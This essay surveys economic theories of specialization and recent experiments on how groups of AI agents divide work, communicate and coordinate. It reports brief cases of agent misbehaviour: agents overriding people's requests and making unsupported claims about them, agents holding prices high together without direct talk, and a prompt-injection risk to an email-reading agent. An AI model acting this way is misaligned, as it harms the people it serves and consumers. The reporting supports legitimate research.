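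In the first round, 93% of the groups had no sensible division of labour. By the last round, 64% of the groups that needed a manager had settled on one manager with rare knowledge and two workers with common knowledge. Of the groups for which a manager was wasteful, 71% had settled on three workers. People can therefore find the efficient hierarchy without discussing it. But groups that had adopted a wasteful manager kept one into the next round 87% of the time, and many participants in groups with the wrong arrangement seemed satisfied with it, so the existence of a manager does not prove that the work needs one.

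### Evidence from manufacturing firms

Bloom and colleagues tested Garicano's theory on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers without telling them that their answers would be scored. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked how many people reported directly to the manager, and whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers with a commercial database of the technology each firm used.

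The researchers used intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites, as their measure of communication. They used two kinds of software to measure access to information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on production, orders, stocks and finance into one system. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps production workers solve technical problems themselves. ERP could also make communication easier, but in a separate survey of IT managers, about three quarters said it gave top managers more and better information, and only about a third said it sped up communication from the top.

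Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and 0.19 less in firms with intranets. (A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ.) Workers in firms with CAD/CAM were about 10 percentage points more likely to control both the pace and the allocation of their work. This is a large difference, since workers had such control in only about 8% of firms, but few firms used the software. Workers in firms with intranets were about 4 points less likely to have this control, a difference that was statistically significant only in some of the alternative analyses, not the main one. Plant managers in firms with CAD/CAM had about 28% more people reporting to them.

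All these results are in the direction Garicano's theory predicts. Bloom and colleagues judged their size by calculating the effect of a 60% increase in the use of each technology, which for ERP and intranets means a rise of about 20 percentage points. ERP would then raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations, and intranets would lower it by 0.040. They consider these effects substantial because the share of employees with college degrees would have to change by 38% to match them. The effects are small, though, compared with the ordinary differences between firms.

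Firms that differ in their technology may also differ in other ways, so Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company started, because firms farther away were less likely to have ERP. In a sample of only 161 firms, this method gave an estimated effect on autonomy nearly ten times as large. A similar method based on the price of data lines also gave a much larger negative effect for intranets, though it was significant only at the 10% level. These estimates are large and imprecise, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

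They also considered whether intranets work mainly by helping plants coordinate with each other. If so, plant managers should need headquarters less and have more autonomy, but the data showed the opposite. Coordination should also matter more in multinational firms, firms active in several industries, and firms whose headquarters are away from the plant, but the effects of intranets did not differ detectably in these firms.

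None of this directly contradicts Dessein and Santos. The survey asked who made decisions, not how many tasks each person did, and a worker with a broad job could still need approval for everything. The evidence Dessein and Santos cite does measure how broad jobs were. Firms with more e-mail, general-purpose computers and computer equipment also had broader job descriptions and more self-managed teams. But computers provide information as well as communication, so the broader jobs could come from workers being able to look things up, as Garicano's theory would suggest.

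### Which outcome to expect

If the company that wants to move its billing software to a new language can specify in advance what every part must accept and produce, narrow specialists can work from the specification while exchanging hardly any messages. Better communication changes little until they start using it to depart from the specification.

Suppose instead that the old code is full of surprises, and that a surprise in one part often requires changes in another. If the specialists then get a channel that conveys only some of these surprises, the company may do better with generalists who each handle several connected parts. It can return to specialists once recipients both get the messages and make the right adjustments reliably enough.

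Narrow workers under a powerful coordinator are likely if the surprises are rare, hard to assign to any particular specialist, and costly for everyone to learn about. One member can then learn the whole system and answer the others' questions. How much the others need to know depends on the cost of learning relative to the cost of asking. In the billing office, both costs are 60% lower in the last row of the table than in the first, but the worker still learns the same four kinds of problem. The only difference is that one manager can help 200 workers instead of 80. If communication and access to knowledge become cheaper at the same rate, the workers may not become any narrower, while the coordinator gains influence over many more of them.

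## Whether the reasons to specialize apply to AI agents

### Copying a skill

In Becker and Murphy's model, narrow jobs are worthwhile because each worker has to learn each of their tasks separately. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and ten tasks, and each task takes 100 hours to learn. Training every worker in all ten tasks would take a million hours, compared with 100,000 if each worker learned only one.

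A developer has to train an AI model only once. If training a model on each of ten tasks costs as much as 100 hours of a worker's time, training it on all ten costs as much as 1,000 hours, and the developer can then run 1,000 copies that each have all ten skills. Giving each copy a single task would save none of that training. In Becker and Murphy's terms, output per member, before subtracting coordination costs, no longer rises with team size, so even a small coordination cost makes a lone generalist the best choice.

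*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, treats copying as a basic difference between people and AI. Skilled people are in fixed supply, while a firm can add copies of a model by paying for the computing. In one of the paper's examples, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each skill, so one weak skill lowers it sharply. A firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. People gain from working with different specialists because few people are good at everything. A model that scores 5 in both skills has a competence of 5 by itself, and adding a second copy doesn't raise it.

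Two AI models with opposite strengths could also form a team like that. A developer might build them if a single model that scored 9 in both skills cost much more to train or run than the two narrow ones. So the copying argument removes the main human reason to specialize only if a broad model costs little more than a narrow one.

### What may still favour narrow agents

Copying a model does not copy what each agent learns while working. If one agent spends an hour reading the database code, its findings are in its own context and not in those of the other copies. The developer can copy that context too, but a context can hold only so much text, and models tend to use it less well as it fills up.

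Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives saving computation as one reason to split up a job. To produce each new token (a word or part of one), a standard language model looks back over all the tokens already in its context. Suppose one agent does five independent subtasks in a row, and each adds 100,000 tokens. When it starts the fifth, its context already contains 400,000 tokens that it doesn't need. Five agents with one subtask each would do only a fifth as much looking back in total. The saving shrinks if the subtasks require much of the same background. If every agent first had to read the same 100,000 tokens, the five together would do more than half as much looking back as the single agent.

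*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared single agents with groups in which one agent could delegate to others. Subagents raised the final score slightly, at several times the cost. The study found evidence that fresh context and self-checking both contributed to the gain, but a single agent could get part of that gain without subagents. On three hard tasks with up to 20 hours of agent time, the groups overtook single agents of equal cost late in the run, unless their code broke. Limited context therefore gives developers some reason to divide long jobs among agents, but those agents can be copies of the same generalist.

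Running a large model on a small job is wasteful, which gives developers a reason to build models whose weights are specialized for narrow tasks. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that agents mostly repeat a few simple tasks. They report that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They wrote the paper at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and several of the small models they cite as evidence are Nvidia's own.

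Suppose a job takes 1,000 requests to a large model at $1 each, and a small model could handle 900 of them for five cents each. Using both models would cut the bill from $1,000 to $145. But if briefing the small model and checking its answers took the large model half as much work as answering those requests itself, the bill would be $595. The small model may also sit idle, because a specialist has to wait for its own kind of work, while a provider can keep a general model busy with requests from many customers. At a twentieth of the price, a specialist that is busy only 5% of the time costs as much per request as a large model that is always busy. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that whether specialists are cheaper depends on the case.

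Small models can also be generalists, though weaker than large ones. The 2025 survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends small models for most agent work by default and large models for hard cases, such as complex reasoning and safety-critical judgment. A developer who follows this advice ends up with agents of different ability, which may or may not be specialists.

Interference in training could be another reason for narrow models. Training on one task changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and can make it worse at them. Belcak and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a general model trained on several formats for sending instructions to software occasionally uses the wrong one. They therefore prefer a small model trained on a single format.

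But learning many things together can also help a model with each one. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that large general models beat small ones trained from scratch for a particular task. Even Eric Drexler, who forecasts extensive specialization in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), writes that training models on everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful". Belcak and colleagues answer that developers can *fine-tune* a small general model, which means training it further on examples of one task. This takes only a few hours of computing on graphics chips. A specialist made this way may keep some of the original model's breadth. Interference therefore looks like a weaker reason for narrow agents than cost.

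More capable models do not remove the constraints of private data and permissions. In a letter Nvidia published in response to the paper, a reader, Alexei Novikov, points out that many financial companies cannot use another company's large model because of personal data and bank secrecy. They could still run a general model on their own computers, if they can afford one. Permissions are a more direct reason to divide work between agents. A company may not want the agent that reads e-mails from strangers to be able to make payments, since one of those e-mails could contain instructions meant to trick it. A separate agent that makes payments can be a copy of the same model, and either could do the other's job if given access.

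Sometimes it also helps to keep agents from reading one another's work. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to 16 subagents work on a hard research question and post their findings on a shared board. The coordinator can stop an agent from reading the board during a task, so that an early guess does not steer its search. When all agents could always read the board, teams stuck with a wrong first guess in 32.2% of runs, compared with 22.3% when the coordinator could restrict reading. Easier communication does not weaken this reason for keeping agents apart, because the benefit comes from limiting what they share.

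### Larger firms of identical agents

Most of *Organizing Intelligence* is about the size and make-up of firms. Imas, Koh and Legg separate *competence*, which is skill at particular kinds of work, from *coordination*, the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces

output per worker = L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^y · 1/(1+m)

L is competence and y is the workers' average coordination ability. The φ (phi) term is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The term (1+m)^y is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues produce, and 1/(1+m) is what they lose by spreading their attention over more people.

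To find the best size, take the logarithm and look at the effect of adding a little to m. The gain from dividing work rises by φ/(1+m)², while the net loss from coordination rises by (1−y)/(1+m). Setting these equal gives

best firm size m* = φ/(1−y) − 1

Competence cancels out of the formula because a model that becomes twice as good at every task produces twice as much in a firm of any size, so the best size stays the same. Better coordination does change the best size. Imas, Koh and Legg set φ to 7/4, which gives the middle column of the table. The last column uses a φ one tenth as large.

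| Coordination ability (y) | Best firm size, φ = 1.75 | Best firm size, φ = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | Agents work separately |
| 0.97 | 57 | 5 |
| 0.995 | 349 | 34 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Once y reaches 1, adding a worker always raises output per worker, so nothing inside the firm limits its size. In a limited market, though, further improvements eventually make the firm smaller again, because fewer agents can produce everything customers will buy.

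Imas, Koh and Legg use the same φ for people and AI. If being able to copy skills removes most of the benefit people get from dividing work, φ should be lower for AI, and the last column may be more accurate. They describe their formula as a little ad hoc and their results as scenarios, not forecasts.

They also cite measurements by Ord in which the output of AI teams grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by about 40% to 60%. With those exponents as y and φ at 7/4, the best firm size is between two and five agents. The measurements leave out the value of finishing sooner, so larger teams may be worthwhile when a customer is in a hurry.

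None of this predicts narrower agents. The model has only one type of AI, and every copy has the same skills. The gain from dividing work also levels off early. With φ at 7/4, dividing work multiplies output per worker by 4.5 in a firm of six, by 5.6 in a firm of 57, and never by more than 5.8. Firms grow as y rises mainly because their members lose less by working together. A very large firm of this kind could be hard to oversee because it has thousands of agents, even if each understands the whole job.

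### Removing hand-offs

If one agent does several steps in a row, nobody has to hand over work between steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects the jobs of people who use AI. In the model, production is a sequence of tasks, and a firm decides which neighbouring tasks to combine into one job. A worker's hourly wage is the sum of the pay for each skill the job requires, and the firm pays that full wage even for hours when the worker needs only one of those skills. Splitting the work among more workers reduces this waste but adds time for hand-offs.

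In their example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2, and take 1, 2 and 2 hours respectively. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The last column of the table, which is not part of their example, applies the same times to AI agents that cost 1 an hour however many skills they have.

| Division of the three tasks | People, if hand-offs took no time | People, with hand-offs | AI agents at a flat price, with hand-offs |
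|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 9 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| One does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 | 5.5 |
| One does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 | 8 |
| One does everything | 30 | 30 | 5 |

For people, three specialists would be cheapest if hand-offs took no time. Once hand-off time is counted, combining the first two tasks is slightly cheaper. For AI agents, one generalist is cheapest if all agents cost the same per hour, and faster hand-offs could at best make the specialists equally cheap. For three specialists to be cheaper in this example, each would have to cost less than about 59% of the generalist's hourly price. Belcak and colleagues report much larger savings than that from small models, so specialists built on them would be much cheaper than the generalist if they could do the tasks as well.

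In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI changes how work is organized by making some hand-offs between people unnecessary. They assume that it does not change the cost of a hand-off. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The AI can do the three middle steps as a *chain*, passing its work from one to the next, and the data scientist checks only the draft report. If different people used to do neighbouring steps, a chain can make it worthwhile to combine their jobs.

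Suppose each check takes ten minutes, and the AI has a 95% chance of getting each step right. If the data scientist checks each of the three steps and has the AI repeat any failures, checking takes 31.6 minutes on average. Checking only the final report takes 11.7 minutes, even though an error anywhere means repeating the whole chain. If the AI gets each step right only half the time, checking each step takes 60 minutes and checking only the final report takes 80. So as AI becomes more reliable, people have a reason to check less often. The calculation assumes that the data scientist can tell from the report whether the data were wrong, which may be the hardest part in practice.

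The AI in the chain covers more of the work than before, but the person sees less of it. People can end up knowing less about what a system is doing even if no agent becomes more specialized.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory by combining a database of the tasks in different occupations with Anthropic's data on how people use its AI. The steps that AI performs do tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to perform a given step in occupations where it also performs the neighbouring ones. They used a GPT model to order the steps, so the results depend partly on how accurately it did this for each occupation.

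### Forecasts of lasting specialists

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler expects large models to become coordinators that direct many small specialists, which would make being a generalist one specialty among many. The argument rests on the computing needed for training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase the two together, so a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the computing to train. By this reasoning, the computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the small models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

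By the same arithmetic, each model with 50 billion parameters would train on a tenth as much text as the large one, so 100 of them would need ten times as much text in total if each is to learn from different material. The 10,000 smallest would need 100 times as much. Many specialized fields have probably not produced that much text. If the models share their training text instead, they will learn many of the same things, and much of the extra capacity will store duplicate knowledge. Drexler says that specialized models need experts to select their data, and expects AI assistants to make this easier.

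One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain their own AI models, but much of the specialized knowledge is in tools that a single agent uses, and people overseeing a system like this may have only one agent's transcript to follow. Easy connections between programs may lead developers to give general-purpose agents more specialized tools instead of building specialized agents.

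It is also unclear whether a coordinator has to be a large general model. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the coordinator only had to choose which earlier solution the subagents should build on next. MiniMax-M2.5, the model that ran the subagents, struggled even with this, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the coordinator. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), however, describes a lightweight model trained specifically to coordinate tools. Drexler thinks a model could direct enormous resources while having few other abilities. Such a coordinator might be able to identify which agent did each part of a job but not explain any of the parts.

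In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further and imagined AI minds joining into much larger ones, the way single cells once joined to form animals. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, but a liver cell can specialize because the rest of the body keeps it alive. By analogy, AI minds inside a larger mind could become far more specialized than any person.

Part of Millidge's argument is about the size of groups. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might rebel. An AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, which would make coordination much easier. But an exact copy is as broad as the original, so this is a reason to expect larger groups, but not more specialized members. Copies can still specialize, as liver cells and nerve cells do despite having almost the same DNA. Their specialties also last, since a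 liver cell does not normally turn into a nerve cell when the body needs one. Millidge, who calls these ideas speculative, also mentions slime moulds. Their cells come together for a time and then separate again, which is closer to how current groups of AI agents work than the lasting roles of cells in a body.

Better communication could either encourage or discourage specialization among AI agents. Coase noted that the telephone lowers the cost of organizing work inside a firm as well as the cost of dealing with outsiders. Similarly, a faster channel makes it easier for an agent to consult a specialist, but also to run more copies of itself.

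### Roles that last for one task

In 2025, developers often wrote agents' roles into their systems by hand. Anthropic's Research feature, for example, had one kind of subagent for searching and another for citations, and its instructions specified how many to start. Epoch AI predicted that these fixed roles would give way to models trained to create other agents and coordinate with them as needed, "at least for the next 1-2 years". Under this forecast, an agent would keep a role such as searching only for as long as the job required it.

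A little over a year later, much of this has happened. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the coordinator chooses each subagent's instructions, context, tools and model when it creates the subagent. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), reports that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to create and direct up to 100 subagents. Moonshot has not published the full method. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the coordinator and the subagents together, rewarding subagents according to how much their reports contributed to the result.

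Developers still fix some roles in advance when they want to be sure a job gets done. In the system that Yoon and colleagues built, most agents take whatever task comes next, but some only review the others' findings. Ordinary program code, which the agents cannot overrule, holds back the final answer until at least one reviewer and one other agent have confirmed it or a time limit passes. The designers made the reviewers specialists to get an independent check, which would be useful even if every agent could do every job.

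A temporary team can also include lasting specialists. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a group whose coordinator creates subagents during the job, and these subagents can have different roles and run on different models. A coordinator could therefore create a tax agent that runs for ten minutes on a model trained only on tax rules. A supervisor who later asks about sales tax needs to know whether the tax agent used that model or a generalist with tax instructions, because a generalist can also read the database agent's work and try to explain it, which the tax model may be unable to do.

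Temporary roles can also become lasting ones. Belcak and colleagues recommend that companies record the requests their agents make to large models, group them by type, and fine-tune a small model on each common type. They estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. A company that converts billing software for many customers could collect that many from its tax agents, then replace them with a cheap model that does little besides convert tax rules. Each time the company does this for another role, it saves money but has one fewer agent that could explain or take over another agent's work. Whether the company continues depends mostly on how much cheaper the small models remain and how often the work changes, since a model trained on last year's requests may fail on this year's.

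## What groups of AI agents do when they can talk

Developers decide whether to replace copies of a general model with cheap specialists, but agents can also divide the work among themselves during a job. If cheap communication leads to specialization, agents that can talk should divide the work more finely than agents that can't. Researchers have seen some groups of agents divide work and others fail to, but most of their experiments compare a group with a single agent, or one model with another. Isolating the effect of communication requires comparing the same agents with and without the ability to exchange messages.

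### Measuring specialization

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, measure specialization with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares how agents spread their actions over different kinds of work. Let Pᵢ(a) be the fraction of agent i's actions that are of kind a, and M(a) the average of that fraction over all n agents. Then

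JSD = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ Pᵢ(a) · log₂(Pᵢ(a)/M(a))

Two agents score 0 if they do the same mix of work and 1 if their work does not overlap at all. Suppose two agents on the billing job only read old code and write new code. If one spends 75% of its actions on reading and the other 25%, the JSD is 0.19. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.53. (For n agents the maximum is log₂ n, or about 4.3 for twenty, so the scores of groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.)

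The score depends on how finely the researcher sorts the actions. If "write code" is a single category, an agent that writes only tax rules looks identical to one that writes only database queries. The score also describes what agents did in one job, not what they can do, so a generalist that spends the whole job writing tests scores the same as a model that can only write tests.

Mieczkowski and colleagues studied pairs of agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks deliver as many soups as they can. They expected the cooks to specialize where two generalists would get in each other's way. Their prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time:

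speed-up from a second generalist = 1 / Σᵢ (f(i)/s(i))

Here f(i) is the share of the total time that step i takes, and s(i) is 2 if both agents can do the step at once and 1 if they cannot. Suppose cooking takes half the time, and the agents can do everything else simultaneously. Two generalists are then twice as fast as one if they have two pots, but only 1.33 times as fast if they have one. When the speedup is low, the second cook may be more useful fetching bowls and serving.

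In the first experiment, the researchers built 3,200 kitchens and trained a pair of agents in each by rewarding them for progress on the soup. They kept the best of five training runs. Most pairs scored near one extreme for specialization, with 49% above 0.9 and 22% below 0.1. Pairs specialized less where the formula predicted a larger speed-up from generalists (correlation −0.49). The average score was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. But pairs specialized more in larger kitchens, which the formula does not explain.

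In the second experiment, all kitchens were the same size. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and a simple classifier based on the formula sorted pairs into specialists and generalists with 91% accuracy.

The third experiment added empty space to a kitchen without changing the best strategy, which for a three-onion soup was for both cooks to do everything. In the largest kitchen, where the agents could walk around in the extra space, they were more specialized and worse at the job than in the smallest. The average JSD was 0.75 rather than 0.31, and the average reward was 6.7 rather than 13.7. The paper's main text also reports this finding for kitchens where the agents could not enter the extra space, but the detailed results show no significant rise in specialization there.

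Mieczkowski and colleagues think that agents specialize in large kitchens because a narrow routine is easier to learn. People specialize for a similar reason in Becker and Murphy's model, but the agents do their learning during training. Ease of learning should matter less for a language model that already knows every step of a job.

The cooks could not send messages, but each could see the whole kitchen, including the other cook, and that was enough for most pairs to divide the work. So agents can specialize without talking, and some of the specialization in a group that does talk would probably have happened anyway.

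### Sharing a forum

Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and had them search 15 software projects for security flaws. For comparison, it also ran a simpler search in which agents worked independently on parts of the code it had assigned to them. Both searches used Claude Mythos Preview. The agents with the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the two searches ran for different lengths of time and covered different code.

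| Search | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a forum, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group with a forum, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
| Independent agents, core directories only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

About half of the group's flaws lay outside the core directories, where the independent agents were not supposed to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core directories. The group is still somewhat ahead in this rough calculation, even though the middle row includes tokens the group used elsewhere. But 21 is a small number of flaws, and chance could account for much of the remaining gap. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, more than half of the independent agents' total but a small part of the group's.

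The choice of model also made a large difference. A group with a forum running on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found 41 flaws.

The group could choose where to search, but Anthropic reports no version in which 45 agents had the same freedom and no forum. The results therefore do not show how much the forum contributed, either overall or to the specialties the agents developed. An agent that has built a tool for finding one kind of flaw has a reason to keep using it, even if it never hears from the others. Anthropic nevertheless predicts that specialization and coordination of this kind will come to dominate uncoordinated search.

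Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, and told others which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. In other groups, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work. These instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

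The models worked together in very different ways, though. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, also got most of its changes accepted. Its agents worked more often on files that others had written, but even they shared little code.

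Agents that keep to their own files are specialized in a sense, but they don't necessarily specialize in one kind of work. An agent that designs, writes and tests its own part of the game may do everything a game developer does. If all the agents worked like this, their JSD by kind of work could be close to zero, even if no two of them ever touched the same file.

Better coordination also did not cause the specialization by file. Sonnet 5 coordinated better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which avoided having to coordinate, but it kept less strictly to separate files. This is the opposite of what the argument from cheap communication predicts, though the evidence comes from a single model. All the groups had a forum, so the differences between them show how models use communication, not what happens without it.

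Communication may also take more resources than it seems to. Anthropic observes that passing on context takes agents about as much work as acting on it. Even if a message arrives instantly, the recipient has to process every token, and it could use those tokens to do the task instead. As in the billing office, the effort of asking matters relative to the alternative, which here is doing the task oneself.

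Identical agents also tend to make the same choices, which makes it harder for them to divide the work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time each created a code branch with the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have used their messages to avoid the duplication.

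### Pooling facts and judging reports

Anthropic also tested whether agents can combine what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. Suppose all four agents know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows a different good thing about the second. The second candidate is better, with four good points to three, but the agents will choose the first if they discuss only what they all know instead of pooling their facts.

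After a discussion, each agent voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

The agents could talk freely, so the gap between the groups and the single agent is a coordination loss that easy communication did not remove. The loss was very large for most models but much smaller for Mythos 5, so it depends heavily on how well agents use the messages they get. The experiment does not show whether the discussion helped, because that would require comparing the groups' answers with votes cast beforehand.

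Anthropic notes that people make the same mistake in such experiments. They talk mostly about what everyone already knows, or fail to press a new fact once the group seems to agree. Making agents trust one another more might help, but it would make them easier to deceive. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

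### Dividing work by price

A market can divide work among agents that send no messages. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market from agents that run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition for when it can act. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions are met acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

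Suppose a search agent bids 2 and finds the right company report. A second agent then pays the search agent 3 for the right to calculate the answer, gets it right and earns a reward of 10. The search agent has made a profit of 1, and the second agent a profit of 7. If the search had found nothing useful, no other agent would have bid, and the search agent would have lost its 2. Agents can therefore earn money by helping the next one, and nobody has to judge each step separately.

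Agents also pay rent between tasks. Those that run out of money are replaced by revised versions of themselves, while rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A new agent slightly outbids every rival in the first auction it can enter, so it always gets at least one chance to act.

Qi and colleagues tested the market on five kinds of work. On questions about company finances, where each agent could use only one of four tools, they also tested the system with parts removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

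| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No revised versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

The average falls by 4.5 points without the auctions and by much more without either way of producing new agents. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from trying many prompts and keeping the good ones, which a developer could also do with a single generalist. In a separate comparison on the same questions, the market scored 60%, while a method in which agents with full tool access improve by sharing their experience scored 50%.

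In mathematics, the market averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent that can write answers of any length. The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% was the best run.

The agents in these markets were already partly specialized at the start. Those for mathematics began as planners, executors and verifiers, and those for finance began with different tools. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the institute where some of the researchers work, confirms that prompts largely defined the roles of the 10 to 17 agents. Selection then refined these roles.

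Qi and colleagues also compared specialists with a generalist by adding an agent with all the tools to the finance market. The generalist briefly multiplied after about eleven tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. According to the paper, the specialists developed more precise rules for when and how to act, while the generalist accumulated broad instructions that were less useful for any particular step. This is some evidence that narrow agents can have an advantage even when they share the same weights, but it comes from one kind of work, and the agents could adapt only through their prompts. John reports that the researchers plan to compare a market and a single model with equal computing budgets, which is the comparison that would matter most to a company.

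*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes another market, in which four agents hold separate collections of documents and a fifth writes the answer. The system learned to send questions to the right collection and succeeded in 73.4% of the last 100 episodes. The designers had fixed the specialties in advance, so the market only had to match each question to the right specialist.

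These markets support Coase's point that specialists do not need a manager. They provide less evidence about the effects of talking, because a bid is a very small message. In Qi and colleagues' system, an agent looks at the state of the work to learn what the others have done, as the cooks did in the kitchen.

### Training agents to work together

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 13 million per agent. In a September 2026 interview about this work, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described groups of agents mainly as a way to do more thinking in less time (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). He said a single agent would use its tokens more efficiently because it would have all the context, but nobody wants to wait years for an answer.

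This is a reason to use more agents, even if they all do the same kind of work. *Organizing Intelligence* also cites the interview as its source for agents settling into independent work during training. In optimization terms, independent work is a *local minimum*, an arrangement that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists. Suppose two agents each solve 40% of their problems alone. If they divide the work before they have learned to use each other's results, they might solve only 20%. With practice, they might reach 60%, but training that rewards immediate success pushes them back towards working alone.

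*88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's Chinese report on the interview, summarizes Brown as saying that agents lose time through messages, repeated work and split context but can still form their own division of labour, review and hierarchy. It also quotes his estimate that the use of many agents deserves at most 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result, and that most of the credit belongs to the strength of the underlying model. This estimate is an insider's judgment rather than a measurement, and it does not separate the effect of messages from the effect of having 10,000 attempts.

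Groups of agents were clearly worse at cooperating a year earlier. *Organizing Intelligence* cites two studies from 2025. In Cemri and colleagues' study, systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because of lost context and poor checking. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%, and uncoordinated groups amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. Both ranges are now mainly of historical use, because Anthropic's tests alone show large differences between models released only months apart.

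Groups of AI agents still have some difficulty working together in late 2026. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several people share something, such as a budget, a program or the money for a group meal. In all four simulated settings, the results were worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Besides not needing to send messages, the single agent had the advantage of not having to represent one person against the others.

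### The effect of messages

Comparing one agent with many changes more than whether agents can communicate. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building groups of agents, points out that adding agents also changes each agent's context and the budget. A better test keeps the number of agents fixed and changes only what they can read or say to one another.

In an experiment by Khatua and colleagues, messages between agents prevented some conflicting edits but did not clearly raise the success rate. In another, by Yoon and colleagues, restricting what agents could read made them less likely to get stuck on a wrong first guess. More communication therefore does not necessarily produce better work.

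In Paliskara and colleagues' group meal task, agents sometimes placed an order without reading the others' messages. The researchers then blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning the task did. The rerun served as a control, since some failures disappear by luck on a second attempt. The messages contained information that could improve the result, but the agents had not used it.

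Agents can also coordinate without a private channel. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, they kept prices high together even after the researchers removed all direct communication, because each could see the others' prices.

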